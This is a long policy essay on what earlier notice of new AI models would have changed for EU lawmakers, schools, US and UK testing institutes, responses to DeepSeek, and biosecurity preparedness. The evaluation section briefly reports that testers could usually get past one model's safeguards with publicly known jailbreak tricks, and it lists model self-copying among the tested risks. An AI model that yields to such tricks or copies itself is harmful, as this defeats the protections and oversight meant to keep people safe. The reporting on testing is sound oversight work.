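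*OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had lobbied officials to weaken the EU's AI Act. In September 2022 the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). OpenAI conceded that people could put the model to high-risk uses. It later said that EU policymakers had asked for the paper, in a reply reprinted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*. The International Business Times quoted a Commission source, recalling a meeting with the company, as saying that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

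GPT-4 had finished training only the month before. In the white paper's introduction, OpenAI described systems it had already deployed, such as GPT-3 and DALL-E. None of these accounts of the exchange mentions GPT-4. OpenAI was explaining its models to the people writing the law, so this was about the best time to tell them about a much stronger one. But it also had a reason not to, since news of such a model would have done little to help its case for lighter rules.

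### The redraft

ChatGPT moved general-purpose models to the centre of the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, said it had revealed a "blind spot", although he had argued before the launch that the law must cover such models. Volpicelli (2023), in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, recounted that two German members of the Parliament gave speeches there that ChatGPT had drafted, to show why AI needed reining in.

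Tudorache and his fellow negotiator, Brando Benifei, reportedly suggested changes to the list of high-risk uses in February 2023. In March they presented a plan for separate duties on general-purpose AI. The Parliament's June text created a category of "foundation models" with a limited set of requirements, instead of classifying the models as inherently high-risk. *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, published by Digital Watch, counts this as a success for OpenAI, which had encouraged the separate category. The company got much of what it wanted, but its influence is hard to determine because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar things.

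By October, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for general-purpose models because they feared the rules would hurt their own start-ups. Some members of the Parliament answered that a law without such rules would be ineffective. In December the two sides reached a preliminary deal. It required all developers of general-purpose AI to meet basic transparency requirements, with an exception for free, open-source models (Deutsch, 2023, *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*). The final Act added heavier duties for the most powerful models, including testing for serious risks. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch.

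### What notice in autumn 2022 would have changed

Lawmakers had considered covering general-purpose AI but were not sure how to do it, or whether they needed to, according to *In global rush to regulate AI, Europe set to be trailblazer*, an Associated Press article carried by the Macau Daily Times. If OpenAI had added a page to its white paper saying that it had trained a model far stronger than GPT-3 and expected to release it within months, that would have helped them decide whether rules were needed. The Council was still negotiating, so governments might have written firmer rules instead of deferring them. The Commission could have begun the impact assessment at once, on its own authority, and Tudorache would have had better evidence for what he was already arguing.

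Notice on 1 September 2022 would have reached lawmakers 90 days before ChatGPT's launch. If they had responded to it as quickly as they did to the launch, the March plan would have been ready in December. If every later step had also come 90 days earlier, the EU would have reached its deal in September 2023. Three months is a generous estimate of the time saved, because it depends on both assumptions.

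The time saved would probably have been less, because most of the negotiations were taken up by disagreements that more information did not settle. Officials in Brussels knew about ChatGPT by January 2023 and GPT-4 by mid-March, yet the three largest member states still opposed strict rules that October. The Act was also a single package, and negotiators were still divided over facial recognition in late 2023, so finishing the chapter on general-purpose models early would not have been enough to complete the law.

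Confidentiality would have been another obstacle. A few Commission officials could have kept OpenAI's secret, but they could not have used it to persuade 27 governments and hundreds of members of Parliament. Those officials had also already received Russell's 20 pages. A company's description of a finished model is stronger evidence than a professor's objection to a list, but the sceptics could have answered that GPT-3 had been on sale for two years without much harm. They changed their minds when they saw millions of people using a chatbot, which OpenAI did not foresee and could not have put in a letter.

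Legislators who learn of one impressive model also risk writing a law to fit it. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* warned in March 2023 against rewriting AI laws after every burst of hype, and reported that Russell had made a similar point in the Parliament. Russell's 2021 criticism was about the structure of the law, and officials could have acted on it without knowing about any particular model.

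Notice in September 2022 would most likely have led to a better Council text and an earlier start on the details, with little effect on the date of the final deal. The resulting Act requires the notice that Brussels lacked. Under Article 52, a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model's training computation passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about twice that threshold. Had the rule existed in 2022, the Commission would probably have heard about GPT-4 by the time OpenAI's white paper arrived.

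## Education: what a school year's notice would have changed

Schools had less time to adjust to ChatGPT than almost any other institution. OpenAI launched it in the middle of the northern hemisphere's autumn term, after teachers had planned the term's work. Hospitals and banks usually have to buy and install new software before their staff can use it, which gives managers some time to think, but pupils needed only a phone and a free account. As Mills Rodrigo (2026) points out in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, the chatbot could do many assignments from simple prompts, and children could pick it up much faster than their teachers.

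Essays and projects written at home were immediately vulnerable to cheating with ChatGPT, because teachers don't watch pupils write them. Supervised exams were much safer. Booth reported in *ChatGPT*, an article for Schools Week, that England's exam boards considered most of their qualifications unaffected for this reason.

### Blocks, reversals and guidance

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in December 2022 to "protect academic honesty" while it weighed the risks and benefits, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. New York City, the largest school district in the United States, confirmed its own block on 3 January 2023, 34 days after the launch. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that a spokesperson cited harm to learning and doubts about safety and accuracy. Chicago and Philadelphia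 left the site open. A county district in Kentucky said nobody had raised concerns about ChatGPT.

New York pupils could still open the site on their own devices and networks, as Chalkbeat noted, so the block did little to protect the homework most at risk. It was also milder than the headlines suggested. David Banks, then the schools chancellor, explained in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the site had been added to the same restricted list as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and that schools could ask for access. Banks (2023) published the essay on 18 May to announce a change of policy. He now thought that "knee-jerk fear" had hidden what AI could do for pupils and teachers, and he promised schools a toolkit and examples of good use.

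That October, the district announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*). In March 2026, 29 months later, it proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. The district shelved the guidelines because parents and teachers objected so strongly.

Australian officials were luckier, because their summer holidays took up much of the first eight weeks after the launch. New South Wales restricted ChatGPT in state schools before the first term began, as SBS's *Cheating with ChatGPT?* reported, and Queensland and Tasmania had followed by 27 January. In *Australian states block ChatGPT in schools*, Pearlman (2023) quoted a New South Wales official who said the ban would last while her department reviewed how to use the technology safely. Tasmania blocked it because OpenAI required users to be at least 18. Vitomir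 Kovanovic, an expert on online learning, called the bans "symbolic", since pupils could use the app outside school. New South Wales had enough time over the holidays to decide on a block, but not to work out what teachers should do instead.

Australia's education ministers agreed in February 2023 to develop a national framework. They approved it on 5 October, for use from the first term of 2024, according to the Australian Department of Education's *The Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools* (2023). The framework has six principles and 25 short statements, one of which is that teachers should make clear how pupils may use AI in each piece of work.

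England's exam boards published advice on AI on 28 March 2023, and the Department for Education set out its position on 29 March, 119 days after ChatGPT's launch. The department advised schools that they "may wish to review" their homework policies (Booth and Walker, *ChatGPT*). It has revised *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023) several times since, most recently in August 2025.

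In May 2023, UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, announced that fewer than 10% of the more than 450 schools and universities in a global survey had institutional policies or formal guidance on generative AI, as AIwire reported in *UNESCO Convenes Global Education Ministers to Address the Impact of Generative AI* (2023). The sample came from UNESCO's own networks of schools and university chairs, according to DJS Research's *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance on generative AI* (2023). Members of such networks are probably better connected than the average school, so the true share may have been even lower.

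### The essay warnings of 2022

Education officials could have anticipated the problem without help from OpenAI. Readers already struggled to tell GPT-3's news stories from human ones, and writing a school essay is a fairly similar task.

Mike Sharples had co-written a book about computers as creative writers and was thinking of ways to promote it when he realised that students could use AI story generators for their essays, he recalled in the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Sharples, 2022). His Twitter thread on what this meant for teaching drew 43,000 engagements.

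In the blog post *New AI tools that can write student essays require educators to rethink*, Sharples (2022) presented a short essay on learning styles that GPT-3 had written after the user typed only the first sentence. The commentator at downes.ca thought it not particularly insightful but good enough to pass. On 9 June 2022, Sharples (2022) wrote in *AI now writes essays* that the technology had "slipped by unnoticed" and was "set to disrupt education". That September, Sharples and Pérez y Pérez (2022) explained in *Transform learning with AI* that a student could type a title and some opening words, press a button and get a few hundred words of plausible text, then add a prompt such as "conclusion" to get more.

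Sharples was describing tools that students could already use, so an exam authority could have checked his claims in an afternoon. If England's Department for Education had started work the day the June post appeared and worked at its later pace, it would have published its guidance on 6 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's launch. But Sharples couldn't tell officials when millions of pupils would start using such tools, and a busy department had some excuse for putting off a problem that few schools had noticed.

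### How long the measures take

Serious effects on homework began almost immediately after launch, so the table compares the lead time alone, nine months or roughly a school year, with how long real measures took.

| Measure | Documented case | Time taken | 3 months' notice | 9 months' notice | 2 years' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim guidance | England, from launch to the department's statement | 4 months | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
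| Teacher training | United States, from launch until half of teachers had some | About 3 years | No | No | No |
| Changed assessment | England, from launch to advice on supervised coursework; New South Wales, from launch to a formal AI policy | 4 months; 13–25 months | No | In part | Probably |
| Changed curriculum | Australia, from ministers' agreement to optional AI material | Up to 28 months | No | No | Possibly |

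Treating the delay as zero is a little harsh, because pupils took up AI over several years. By 2025, 54% of students were using it, according to figures from the research organisation RAND in eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). A measure introduced a few months late could still have covered most of the eventual use.

England's four months included Christmas and the weeks officials spent working out whether ChatGPT mattered. A department with a letter from OpenAI could probably have finished a month sooner, so three months would have been about enough for short advice. Guidance takes longer when many governments have to agree on it. The Australian framework took about eight months to approve, and schools began using it about four months later.

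Training spreads slowly. In early 2024, more than seven in ten of the 553 teachers whom Education Week (2024) surveyed had received none on using AI in the classroom. By October 2024 the share was almost 60%, and by autumn 2025 it was 50%, according to Heubeck (2026) in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*

Some districts were much faster. In autumn 2023, roughly a year after the launch, 23% of the about 200 districts RAND surveyed had already trained teachers on AI. A year later it was 48% of about 300, as Banerji (2025) reported in *More Teachers Than Ever Before Are Trained on AI*. With a school year's notice, then, perhaps a fifth of American districts would have offered some training by launch day. It might not have been much, since 13 of the 14 districts RAND interviewed made their training voluntary, and some provided it through short emails and newsletters.

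A single teacher can change an assignment within a week. At St Andrew's Cathedral School in Sydney, pupils already began take-home tasks in class and handed in a draft, so a very different final version would have stood out. England's exam boards likewise told schools in March 2023 to have pupils do some coursework "under direct supervision". The New South Wales assessment authority developed its AI policy in 2024, according to AACRAO's *How education departments across Australia are cracking down on students using AI*. It makes unapproved use of AI in an assignment a breach of academic integrity. Neither the exam boards nor the New South Wales authority replaced coursework with another kind of test, which would presumably have taken longer.

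Australia's national curriculum authority has published optional material that helps teachers bring AI into existing subjects. The Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, which ministers endorsed in June 2025, lists this material as finished, so it took at most 28 months from the ministers' first agreement. A compulsory change would also need new lessons and teachers able to teach them, and two years would probably be too short.

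South Australia never banned ChatGPT in its schools and instead built a safer chatbot, EdChat, with Microsoft. Work began in 2023, and the state announced in September 2025 that all public secondary students would get it from the next term (South Australian Department for Education, *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools*, 2025). Two years' notice might not have been enough for this measure either.

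With nine months' notice, English officials would have learned of ChatGPT around the beginning of March 2022. At the pace they showed later, they would have published guidance by the end of June, and schools could have supervised more coursework from September. The guidance actually came about two-thirds of the way through the school year. The gain would have been modest, and most teachers would still have had no training when they first encountered ChatGPT.

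However, OpenAI could hardly have given that much notice. It had only just begun selling the underlying model, and the free website that made the model matter to schools came much later. Two years' notice would have meant writing to ministries in November 2020, when the company had only GPT-3 to show them. Retraining teachers or rewriting a curriculum would have had to start from general warnings like Sharples's.

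### After three more years

By spring 2026, schools had known about ChatGPT for more than three years, longer than any notice period in the table. If their main problem had been a lack of time, they should have caught up by then.

Many schools still had no clear rules on AI. In October 2025, only 13% of those surveyed by Education Week (2026) said their district had an AI policy and had made it clear to both students and teachers. In Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* (2026), a survey of 545 American teachers in April and May 2026, 33% said their school had a formal policy on students' use of AI, and 52% had received no guidance from their school or weren't sure what it was. The margin of error was five percentage points. Similarly, about one in three middle and high school students told RAND that their school had a schoolwide rule on using AI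 for homework, according to K-12 Dive.

Gallup asked 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026 about guidance on using AI in their own work. Malek Ash and Senseman (2026) reported in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18% had some formal guidance, 48% had only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% had none. Most teachers who had guidance on a task said it neither encouraged nor discouraged using AI.

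Schools have made progress. CSBA's *Teachers slow to embrace AI* cites a RAND finding from autumn 2023 that only 5% of 231 districts had adopted AI policies for students. The share of teachers without any training fell to 42% in early 2026. In the Ipsos poll, 39% of teachers said they were requiring more work in class, and the same share said they were requiring more work by hand. Teachers could have made both changes in the first week of 2023 without approval from a ministry.

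The gap between rich and poor districts is the strongest evidence that time was not the main constraint. All districts learned of ChatGPT on the same day, but by autumn 2024 nearly 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones. RAND's researchers attribute this partly to poorer districts having less money and staff time. Half of the 14 district leaders they interviewed also struggled to find trainers who understood AI in schools, and AI training had to compete with other training. Earlier notice from OpenAI would not have given districts more money, staff time or trainers.

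Some teachers don't want the training either. In Education Week's survey of 651 teachers in February and March 2026, 13% were not at all eager to learn more about using AI in their teaching, and another 24% were only slightly eager. Notice might even have widened the gap between districts, since those with spare staff would have been best able to use it.

Universities have more technical expertise than most schools, but many are still catching up too. Media & Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal* cites a 2025 UNESCO survey in which 19% of higher education institutions had a formal AI policy. By 2025/26, 95% of British undergraduates were using generative AI.

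### Rules for tools that keep changing

The problem schools faced kept changing between 2023 and 2026, though, as developers released stronger models and built them into software that schools already used. In 2023 a district could block one website, but by 2026 Google's Gemini could appear when pupils ran an ordinary search on a school laptop, as Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) noted.

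Research has not kept up either. Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a review that identified more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 high-quality studies of AI's effects in schools. None of the 20 tested a tool for pupils in American schools. By the time researchers publish a careful evaluation, the tool may have changed. On this view, each new model set schools back, and advance notice of each would have helped.

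This is a good reason for the lack of advice on particular products, but a weaker one for the lack of basic rules. In 2022, GPT-3 could already write a passing essay, and a rule that pupils must write a first draft in class works just as well against a better model. The English exam boards kept their advice and amended it. One later version from JCQ, the council that represents them, added two examples from real malpractice cases and a few new duties for schools. Australia's taskforce concluded that the 2023 framework had anticipated later risks such as deepfakes, although it was reviewing its own work. Broad principles stay useful for longer than lists of approved apps, but they leave more for teachers to decide, and many teachers say they want clearer direction.

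The two largest American school districts have now gone back to restricting AI. On 2 September 2026, New York barred pupils up to eighth grade, about 600,000 children, from using AI in class and limited high school students to a few approved tools. Hours later, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for its estimated 378,000 students. Dale (2026) reports that the announcement surprised members of the Los Angeles school board. The district's chief academic officer called AI "an emerging technology" and said the district would keep adapting.

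Both districts have a year to write longer-term policies, about as long as a school year's notice would have given them in 2022. Los Angeles had also described its first block as a pause for assessment. Some of the questions they have to settle, such as whether a five-year-old should talk to a chatbot at all, don't depend on what the next model can do.

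## Government testing of new models, and DeepSeek, mid-2023 to early 2025

After ChatGPT and GPT-4, the American and British governments tried to learn about new models earlier. The White House collected promises from developers, the Commerce Department ordered them to report, and both countries founded institutes that could test models before launch. By late 2024 the institutes were getting brief access to new American models. None of these arrangements covered the model that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released in January 2025.

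### The voluntary commitments

The White House meeting with AI executives in May 2023 led to voluntary commitments on 21 July from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). They agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. Most were already using outside testers, according to the article Deccan Herald carried.

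None of the companies promised to tell a government about a particular model before launching it. In the full text, reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, they commit to set up or join a forum for sharing information on new capabilities, and to engage with governments "as appropriate". A company could arguably have met that commitment just by attending meetings.

The promises about particular models also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. Similar promises in 2022 would not have covered ChatGPT, because OpenAI was already selling the model it was built on. When more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compared each new model with the same company's previous best. This was a better test for companies behind the leaders, because their new models might never have counted under the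 July wording.

### The duty to report

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made reporting compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required developers to tell the Commerce Department about planned and ongoing training and how they protected the finished model from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. The order singled out biological weapons, hacking, models copying themselves, and the use of software tools to affect real or virtual events.

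Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the general threshold. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), the department acknowledged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It thought that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters. The order was aimed at the next generation of models, on the assumption that dangerous ones would need much more computing power.

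Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described the order as requiring companies to share test results before public release. But the order's reporting section calls for information "on an ongoing basis" and doesn't mention a release date. The rule the department proposed in September 2024 would have added a timetable. Every quarter, companies would declare any training runs above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions.

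GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If this rule had existed then, with a low enough threshold, the next quarterly date would have been 15 October. If officials had sent their questions that day, OpenAI would have owed them its test results by mid-November, four months before the launch. That would have given the invented examination authority plenty of time to move drafting into the classroom, if anybody had told it. If a developer finished a model just after one quarterly date and launched it before the next, the public could still have had the model before officials had the test results, although officials would have known that a large model was coming.

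The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. According to its *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had reported red-team results, large computing clusters and plans to train powerful models. The law keeps such reports confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) noted that little was publicly known about how the exchanges had worked, so it's impossible to say whether officials learned of any capability from them before the public did.

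President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The duty to report test results ended that day and work on the quarterly rule stopped, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Reporting had been compulsory for less than a year, counting from the first survey. The arrangement Trump created in June 2026 is voluntary.

### The first year of the testing institutes

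Britain turned its AI taskforce into UK AISI in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced there that leading developers and governments would work together to test new models before release. The US Commerce Department founded CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), at about the same time. Its legal basis was separate from Biden's order, as The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* (2025) pointed out, so revoking the order did not automatically close it.

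UK AISI had trouble getting models at first. In 2024 the AI Safety Newsletter summarised a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before launch. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement." The institute was more positive, writing that it had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies, but it named none of them. Secrecy about unreleased models makes it hard to tell which account was right.

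Access had improved by June 2024, when UK AISI tested a nearly final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its US counterpart, CAISI, under an agreement the two institutes had signed in April. The blog post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred from Anthropic's silence on the details that the testers had only shallow access. If so, they might have missed abilities that users would later find with more time and better methods. In August, CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that autumn the two institutes jointly tested one new model from each company.

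### What the institutes found in Sonnet and o1

Anthropic launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI launched o1 on 5 December. The institutes published summaries in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The table compares each new model with the best of the older models tested alongside it.

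| Test | New Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving another AI model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model was a dramatic advance on these measures. The new Sonnet was somewhat better than its rivals at most tasks, and o1 was generally no better, though it solved three cryptography challenges that no other model tested had solved. Sonnet's most worrying result was that testers could usually get around its safeguards with publicly known tricks. In biology, it did worse than human experts on most multiple-choice questions. But US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that it beat the experts on questions about DNA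 and protein sequences when it had software tools.

The two sets of British hacking results also show how much a score can depend on the testers. In October, the best of the four models tested solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks. In December, the same four were compared with o1, and the best of them solved 46%. Since the four models were the same, the ten-point rise must have come from chance or changes in the tests and the software around the models. The rise is as large as the gap between o1 and the best older model in the American hacking test.

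The institutes tested pre-release versions for what they called a "limited period", without giving its length. They had to spend part of it on practice runs and on fixing problems in their own software. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools, so the final one may have been more capable. OpenAI had also been selling o1-preview, an earlier version, for 12 weeks when it launched o1, so any agency could already have bought access and learned a good deal about how this kind of model behaved.

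The developers received the findings before launch, and the public could read them four weeks after Sonnet launched and 13 days after o1 did. Both reports caution against using the results to judge whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests but omits the results. None of these documents names an agency that changed a rule, a plan or a security measure because of the test results.

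Some information probably reached people who could use it. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped with the American hacking tests of o1, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The cryptography result would have interested the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, but nearly all the other results were on a par with those of models already on sale, so there was little for an agency to do. The tests were useful practice, though none of the models was alarming, and the tests would have been more useful if one had been.

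### DeepSeek's releases before R1

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, DeepSeek released R1. The company, based in Hangzhou and owned by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, had been publishing models since November 2023. Like o1, R1 was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. By DeepSeek's own figures, it roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. Anyone could download it for free and use it commercially.

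A week later, on Monday 27 January, the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17% of its value, or about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered. Investors feared that if a good model could be trained so cheaply, developers would buy fewer chips.

| Date | Release | What outsiders could learn | Days before the market fall |
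|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2024 | V2 | A cheap, capable model that started a price war in China | 266 |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek had a reasoning model close to o1-preview | 68 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | The base model for R1, with a paper on its design and cost | 32 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | The finished reasoning model and how DeepSeek trained it | 7 |

The $5.576 million figure that alarmed investors came from DeepSeek's December paper on V3. It was based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The paper explicitly excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also left out salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000. A rental price is also a poor guide to the cost of building a data centre. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500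 million on chips over its history.

Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Other officials focused mainly on data going to China. Italy's Garante, which had acted against ChatGPT in 2023, ordered DeepSeek on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan told government agencies not to use the service, and Australia banned it from government devices on 4 February. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended in mid-February. These measures did not restrict the model itself, which people could still run on their own computers.

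### A surprise about attention

Some of what DeepSeek announced on 20 January was new. Its earlier preview had been available only through its website and had rivalled o1-preview, which was weaker than o1. With R1, DeepSeek caught up with o1 within 46 days of o1's launch, and it published its method. Even specialists who expected a good Chinese reasoning model may not have expected this one so soon. Bommasani and colleagues later included R1 among eight notable frontier models of March 2025, so its abilities were not just hype.

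But if R1's abilities had caused the shock, investors should have reacted on 21 January. They reacted six days later, after DeepSeek's free app had climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart. The cost figure had been public for a month and was for a different model, V3. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that V3 was the real innovation and should have drawn attention when it came out, and that its cost was in line with the usual decline in training costs. The dates support his argument, though he runs a competitor and was calling for tighter limits on chip sales to China.

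For most officials, then, the main surprise was how much attention R1 received. As with ChatGPT, the capability was largely public before a free app made it famous. The most useful information for policymakers was in the V3 paper, which said that DeepSeek had trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with American export limits, and the United States had allowed its sale to China until late 2023. An official working on export controls could have read the paper over the New Year.

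### Models from outside the arrangements

No American or British office was entitled to hear about R1 in advance. DeepSeek had made no commitments to the White House, and the proposed reporting rule covered only American companies and people in the United States. Biden's order had also required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but DeepSeek used its own chips in China.

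Even if DeepSeek had been an American company, it would not have had to report V3. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and uses 37 billion parameters to process each one. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which puts V3's training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. As developers train their models more efficiently, more models will fall below a fixed threshold.

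The gap extended beyond DeepSeek, since three of the eight frontier models on Bommasani and colleagues' list came from Chinese developers. The Chinese government may well have known more than others did, because it requires companies to register public chatbots and Liang attended a meeting with the Chinese premier on the day R1 came out. But other governments could hardly count on Beijing to tell them.

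They could, however, watch public releases without any agreement. The preview came out 61 days before R1, about twice the access period in Trump's 2026 order. From 26 December, a testing institute could have downloaded V3 and examined it without the developer's permission or a launch deadline. At least one part of the American government was paying attention, since the Navy warned its personnel on 24 January, three days before the market fell, not to use DeepSeek.

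This is a good answer for a developer that publishes as much as DeepSeek did, but it requires staff who read Chinese papers, test the models promptly and can get a busy minister to listen. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1, although it may have briefed officials privately before then. Watching gives no lead time if a developer releases a dangerous model without a preview. An institute that starts testing on launch day can warn other agencies, but it is too late to ask the developer to wait, and thousands of people may already have copies.

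## Biosecurity: what governments did when developers warned them first

DeepSeek had no reason to tell Washington about R1, but American developers volunteered warnings about biology. In 2023, almost two years before they treated any of their own models as a serious danger, they began telling the US government that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. This gave officials far more time to prepare than they had before ChatGPT or GPT-4. Officials used some of that time well, but the safeguard they worked on most, a requirement to check orders for synthetic DNA, was still not fully in force in December 2026.

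### What the developers said

On 25 July 2023, four days after seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments, Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified before a Senate subcommittee. According to *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether language models could supply the specialised knowledge for misusing biology that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said the models of the day could supply some of this knowledge, "but incompletely and unreliably". He warned of a substantial risk that, if progress continued and developers didn't add safeguards, models would supply all of it within two to three years.

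Amodei's warning was general but good. It pointed to the period between July 2025 and July 2026, whereas OpenAI's 2019 forecast about language models gave no date. Anthropic had also privately briefed several US officials, and Amodei said they all found the results disquieting.

He then asked for better security for chips and AI models, mandatory safety tests before release, and money for research on testing. None of these requests concerned DNA orders, disease surveillance or vaccines, so even a senator who believed all of his testimony would not have come away with a plan for dealing with an outbreak.

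Some members of Congress were already working on biosecurity. Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to White House officials about AI and biosecurity in October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's launch, according to a chronology in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Members of both chambers introduced bills on synthetic DNA in the week before Amodei testified.

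The next warnings were about models that already existed or were coming soon. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including better protection against theft of the model and filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. On 18 June, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach the "High" level in biology on its risk scale. At that level, a model could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High.

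OpenAI's statement was close to advance notice because it concerned models in development, but it didn't name the models or give dates. Anthropic announced its safeguards on launch day, so the public announcement gave officials no lead time, although government testers may have heard earlier.

### Four measures and how long they take

Laboratories order custom-made DNA online. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Someone with excellent advice from a chatbot may still need to buy DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins call this the key chokepoint because it is where a design on a computer becomes physical material.

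Laboratory rules restrict research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Disease surveillance, such as testing patients or sewage, can reveal an outbreak sooner, though it can't prevent an attack. Stockpiles of vaccines, drugs and protective equipment limit the harm once people are ill.

| Measure | Documented American case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance on DNA screening | From the request for comments in August 2020 to publication in October 2023 | 38 months |
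| Compulsory DNA screening for federally funded researchers | From the order of May 2025 to full force in October 2027 | 29 months |
| Laboratory rules | From the same order to a new policy in July 2026 | 14 months |
| Disease surveillance | From the launch of a national sewage-testing network in September 2020 to public national data | 17 months |
| A new vaccine | From the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome to the first American authorisation | 11 months |

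The dates for the voluntary guidance come from the Federal Register (2023). The Covid vaccine was developed unusually quickly because governments funded it as an emergency and scientists had already worked on related viruses. In 2004 the US government ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, but it cancelled the contract two years later without having received any. Officials can buy existing drugs and masks much faster than they can get a new vaccine.

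Even the fastest of these measures took 11 months, so governments have to start them based on general warnings, as with legislation. Amodei's forecast gave them 24 to 36 months, which was long enough for most of the measures in the table.

Notice of a particular model also doesn't tell officials which disease to prepare vaccines for. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article, reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness because both help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. A government that accepts her argument can fund them without waiting for notice of the next model.

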